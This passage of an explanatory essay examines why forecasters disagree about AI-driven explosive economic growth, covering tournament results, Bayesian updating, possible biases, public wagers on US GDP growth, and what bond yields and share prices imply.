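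The superforecasters moved towards each other on when an advanced AI system would arrive. The spread of their answers shrank by 38 percent during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35 percent. This would be expected if people gave more weight to arguments from their own group, but it could also be because superforecasters are used to adjusting towards a consensus.

We can't yet tell from the forecasts' accuracy which group to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on them, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants had also agreed more about near-term progress in AI than about its long-term risks, according to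 *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. When people expect similar things by 2030 and very different things by 2100, the next few years of news will fit both views. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are also weak evidence of what the same people would think now.

### The follow-up was about catastrophe

The tournament covered dozens of topics, so perhaps nobody had time to take the other side's arguments seriously. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. Participants spent 20 to 80 hours reading and discussing, and had to summarise their opponents' arguments to their opponents' satisfaction. Asterisk's essay on explosive growth cites this as a second failure to converge.

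The original study was about AI risk, not economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a debate over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The worried group, all experts, put the chance at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the study's later journal version, is also about risk.

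People can expect explosive growth without expecting a catastrophe, and vice versa. So although the study is good evidence that long, careful argument about AI's distant effects can fail to change people's minds, it did not test whether argument changes their growth forecasts. The tournament is still the only direct test of that, and it relies on a handful of AI experts.

### Weak evidence and strong starting beliefs

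The essay's author, a sceptic who argued against Besiroglu in a 2023 debate, thinks people fail to persuade each other because the arguments on both sides are weak. For example, the growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's model depends on assumptions that we can't confirm by looking at past economies. So people rely on what the author calls "a lifetime of evidence that shapes our starting beliefs", hardly any of it about AI.

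Bayes' rule multiplies a person's starting odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and another gives it 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. If both see evidence that is twice as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that is not, the first rises to 9.5 percent and the second to 40 percent, so the gap between them widens. Evidence that was 20 times as likely would bring them to 51 and 87 percent.

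Arguments for fast growth usually fall well short of 20 to 1, and Besiroglu's estimate of what an artificial worker would cost is an example. According to a summary of a talk in Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, a chip costing roughly 50,000 dollars could earn back its price within a year if software used it as efficiently as the brain. A sceptic can accept the chip's price and speed and still doubt that software will use it that efficiently.

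Starting beliefs don't fully explain the tournament results, though. The superforecasters' odds halved, from 1 in 19 to 1 in 39. If the AI experts had judged the arguments the same way, their estimate would have fallen from 25 percent to about 14. It didn't move, so the groups must also have disagreed about what the arguments showed, or ignored some of them.

AI Frontiers is more optimistic than the essay that the two sides will come to agree. It traces the spread of forecasts to three assumptions that already produce testable predictions. If that is right, the two sides' views will move closer as results come in, even though debate has not changed them.

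### Habits, interests and surroundings

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, which is called anchoring. Karger and colleagues' survey showed all the groups past growth rates, so anchoring could help explain why their median forecasts for 2030 were almost identical. It doesn't help explain why some AI experts still forecast growth of more than 10 percent.

Moll and Imas suspect that the wording of forecasts also misleads optimists. They cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but Douglas's phrase doesn't specify how often output would double. One doubling in the decade would require growth of 7 percent a year, two would require 15, and ten would require 100. Moll and Imas think most people's forecasts would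 fall if they started from the level of output instead.

**Professional habit.** Besiroglu argues that economists tend to study what happens when an existing technology becomes cheaper and more widespread, and give less thought to new kinds of capability. Acemoglu's calculation, which adds up savings on tasks that people do now, fits that description. *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar accusation. But economists also built several of the models in which growth explodes, and superforecasters, most of whom are not economists, were as doubtful as economists were. At most, professional habit explains which objections economists raise first.

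**Financial interest.** People who sell AI benefit when others expect a great deal from it. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May thinks most of these sellers sincerely believe their own forecasts, and adds that critics have incentives too. Writers and artists whose work AI threatens may accept poor arguments against it.

A forecaster's financial interests can also follow from their beliefs. Erdil and Besiroglu published their case for explosive growth in 2023, two years before they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Jones joined Anthropic after finishing his article on weak links, which is cautious about growth. Who pays a forecaster is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but both of these arguments came before the jobs.

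Moll and Imas's main explanation is that people extrapolate from their immediate environment. An engineer at an AI company may have watched a team's output double within a year, and would naturally expect the same in hospitals and on building sites. Economists can make the same mistake, because they mostly work at universities, where lectures and committees have changed little.

This explanation is plausible, but Moll and Imas give no measurements to support it. It also doesn't fit the typical AI expert in Karger and colleagues' survey, who expected growth of less than 4 percent in the late 2020s even under rapid progress. However, the few industry staff who took part may have been unusually cautious.

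Moll and Imas also suggest that people may be swayed by the elegant mathematics of growth theory. An equation in which output becomes infinite on a certain date is more exciting than a list of reasons why that won't happen.

### The growth bet

Forecasters lose little if they are wrong, so some people on both sides have bet money on their forecasts. Moll and his opponents agreed to their bet on the social network X in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms.

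The philosopher William MacAskill bet Moll 10,000 dollars against 40,000 that US real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, and Tom Cohen each bet Andrew Ho 25,000 dollars against 100,000 on the same outcome. Together the three bet 60,000 dollars against 240,000, so they would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent.

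The bettors will compare each quarter's GDP per person with the highest level from any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession won't settle the bet. If GDP per person peaked at 100, fell to 90 and reached 104 a year later, it would have grown 15.6 percent in a year but be only 4 percent above its old peak. They will count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. They will adjust the stakes for inflation, and nobody has to deposit the money in advance.

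Moll would still win the bet in many scenarios that most people would call a boom. If output per person grew 10 percent a year until 2033, it would nearly double, and the fast-growth side would get nothing. So the bet tests forecasts of 30 percent growth much better than it tests Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent.

The odds are also a rough guide to what the bettors believe. They imply that Moll thinks the chance is below 20 percent, but he could think it is 15 percent or 0.1 percent. Someone who expects a boom might want better odds than the probability alone would justify, because they would be much richer by then and the winnings would be worth less to them. If AI caused a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pay. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other extreme risks, which might value money more in a boom than he would.

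The bet seems to have grown since then. According to EconoTimes, Arnold Kling said in November that Moll stood to lose 80,000 dollars or win 20,000, and listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson against it. That would fit a second bet on the same terms as Moll's with MacAskill. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the wager a genuine disagreement and favors Moll's side.

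Others have bet on longer periods. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output, or world energy use, exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Caplan says Barnett "seems likely to beat me" in their earlier bet about AI, but offers to bet against him on growth too. Caplan seems to have changed his mind about AI but not about economic growth.

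### Interest rates and share prices

Financial markets combine the views of far more people, with far more money at stake. If investors expected to be much richer in 20 years, they would have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which would push up interest rates. In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate is

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where ρ measures impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how much people dislike having less at one time than at another. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Some economists therefore read the low level of long-term rates as a sign that investors expect neither a boom nor a disaster.

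In 2025 long-dated US government bonds with inflation protection yielded between 2 and 3 percent, far below 11 percent. That is strong evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but much weaker evidence against their giving it a one in five chance. A bond's price is an average of its value across possible futures, and a future with high interest rates adds very little to that average because money paid 30 years from now is worth almost nothing in it. The table uses the same formula and assumes that growth either stays at 2 percent or jumps to 10 percent immediately.

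| Chance of 10% growth | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |

Yields move by 0.7 points for many other reasons. The real yield on ten-year bonds rose from about −1 percent in late 2021 to about 2 percent two years later, roughly what the table gives for an even chance of a boom. But the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation at the time, which is the more obvious cause.

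People who think markets underrate AI add that investors who expect a boom can't easily correct the price. They would have to borrow heavily for decades, and their reward would arrive when everyone was already rich. Sceptics can reply that traders don't need to wait for the boom, because they would profit as soon as other investors agreed with them.

A model by the economist Jessica Wachter shows how a large chance of an AI boom can coexist with modest interest rates. As she describes it in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth*, there is a 50 percent chance of a large boom in each of two years, and two booms in a row produce what she calls the singularity. The safe interest rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point. Wachter chose the odds and the two-year period partly to match the industry's own forecasts, so the model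 is not evidence that those forecasts are right.

Share prices are even harder to interpret, because a boom would raise both future profits, which push prices up, and the interest rate investors use to discount them, which pushes prices down. When dividends grow at a steady rate *g*, the price is the dividend divided by (*r* − *g*). With γ at 1, *r* − *g* equals ρ, so shares cost 100 times their dividends whether growth is 2 percent or 10. If γ is higher, faster growth makes shares cheaper relative to dividends. High prices for AI companies may mean only that investors expect them to take business from other firms.

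Share prices may also respond only weakly to investors' beliefs. Chaudhry (2022), in *Do Subjective Growth Expectations Matter for Asset Prices?*, estimates that raising investors' expectations of annual growth by 1 percent raises share prices by only 0.07 to 0.16 percent, about a tenth of what standard models predict. If so, investors could become much more optimistic about AI with little effect on share prices, and a rise in AI shares could come mostly from something other than growth forecasts.
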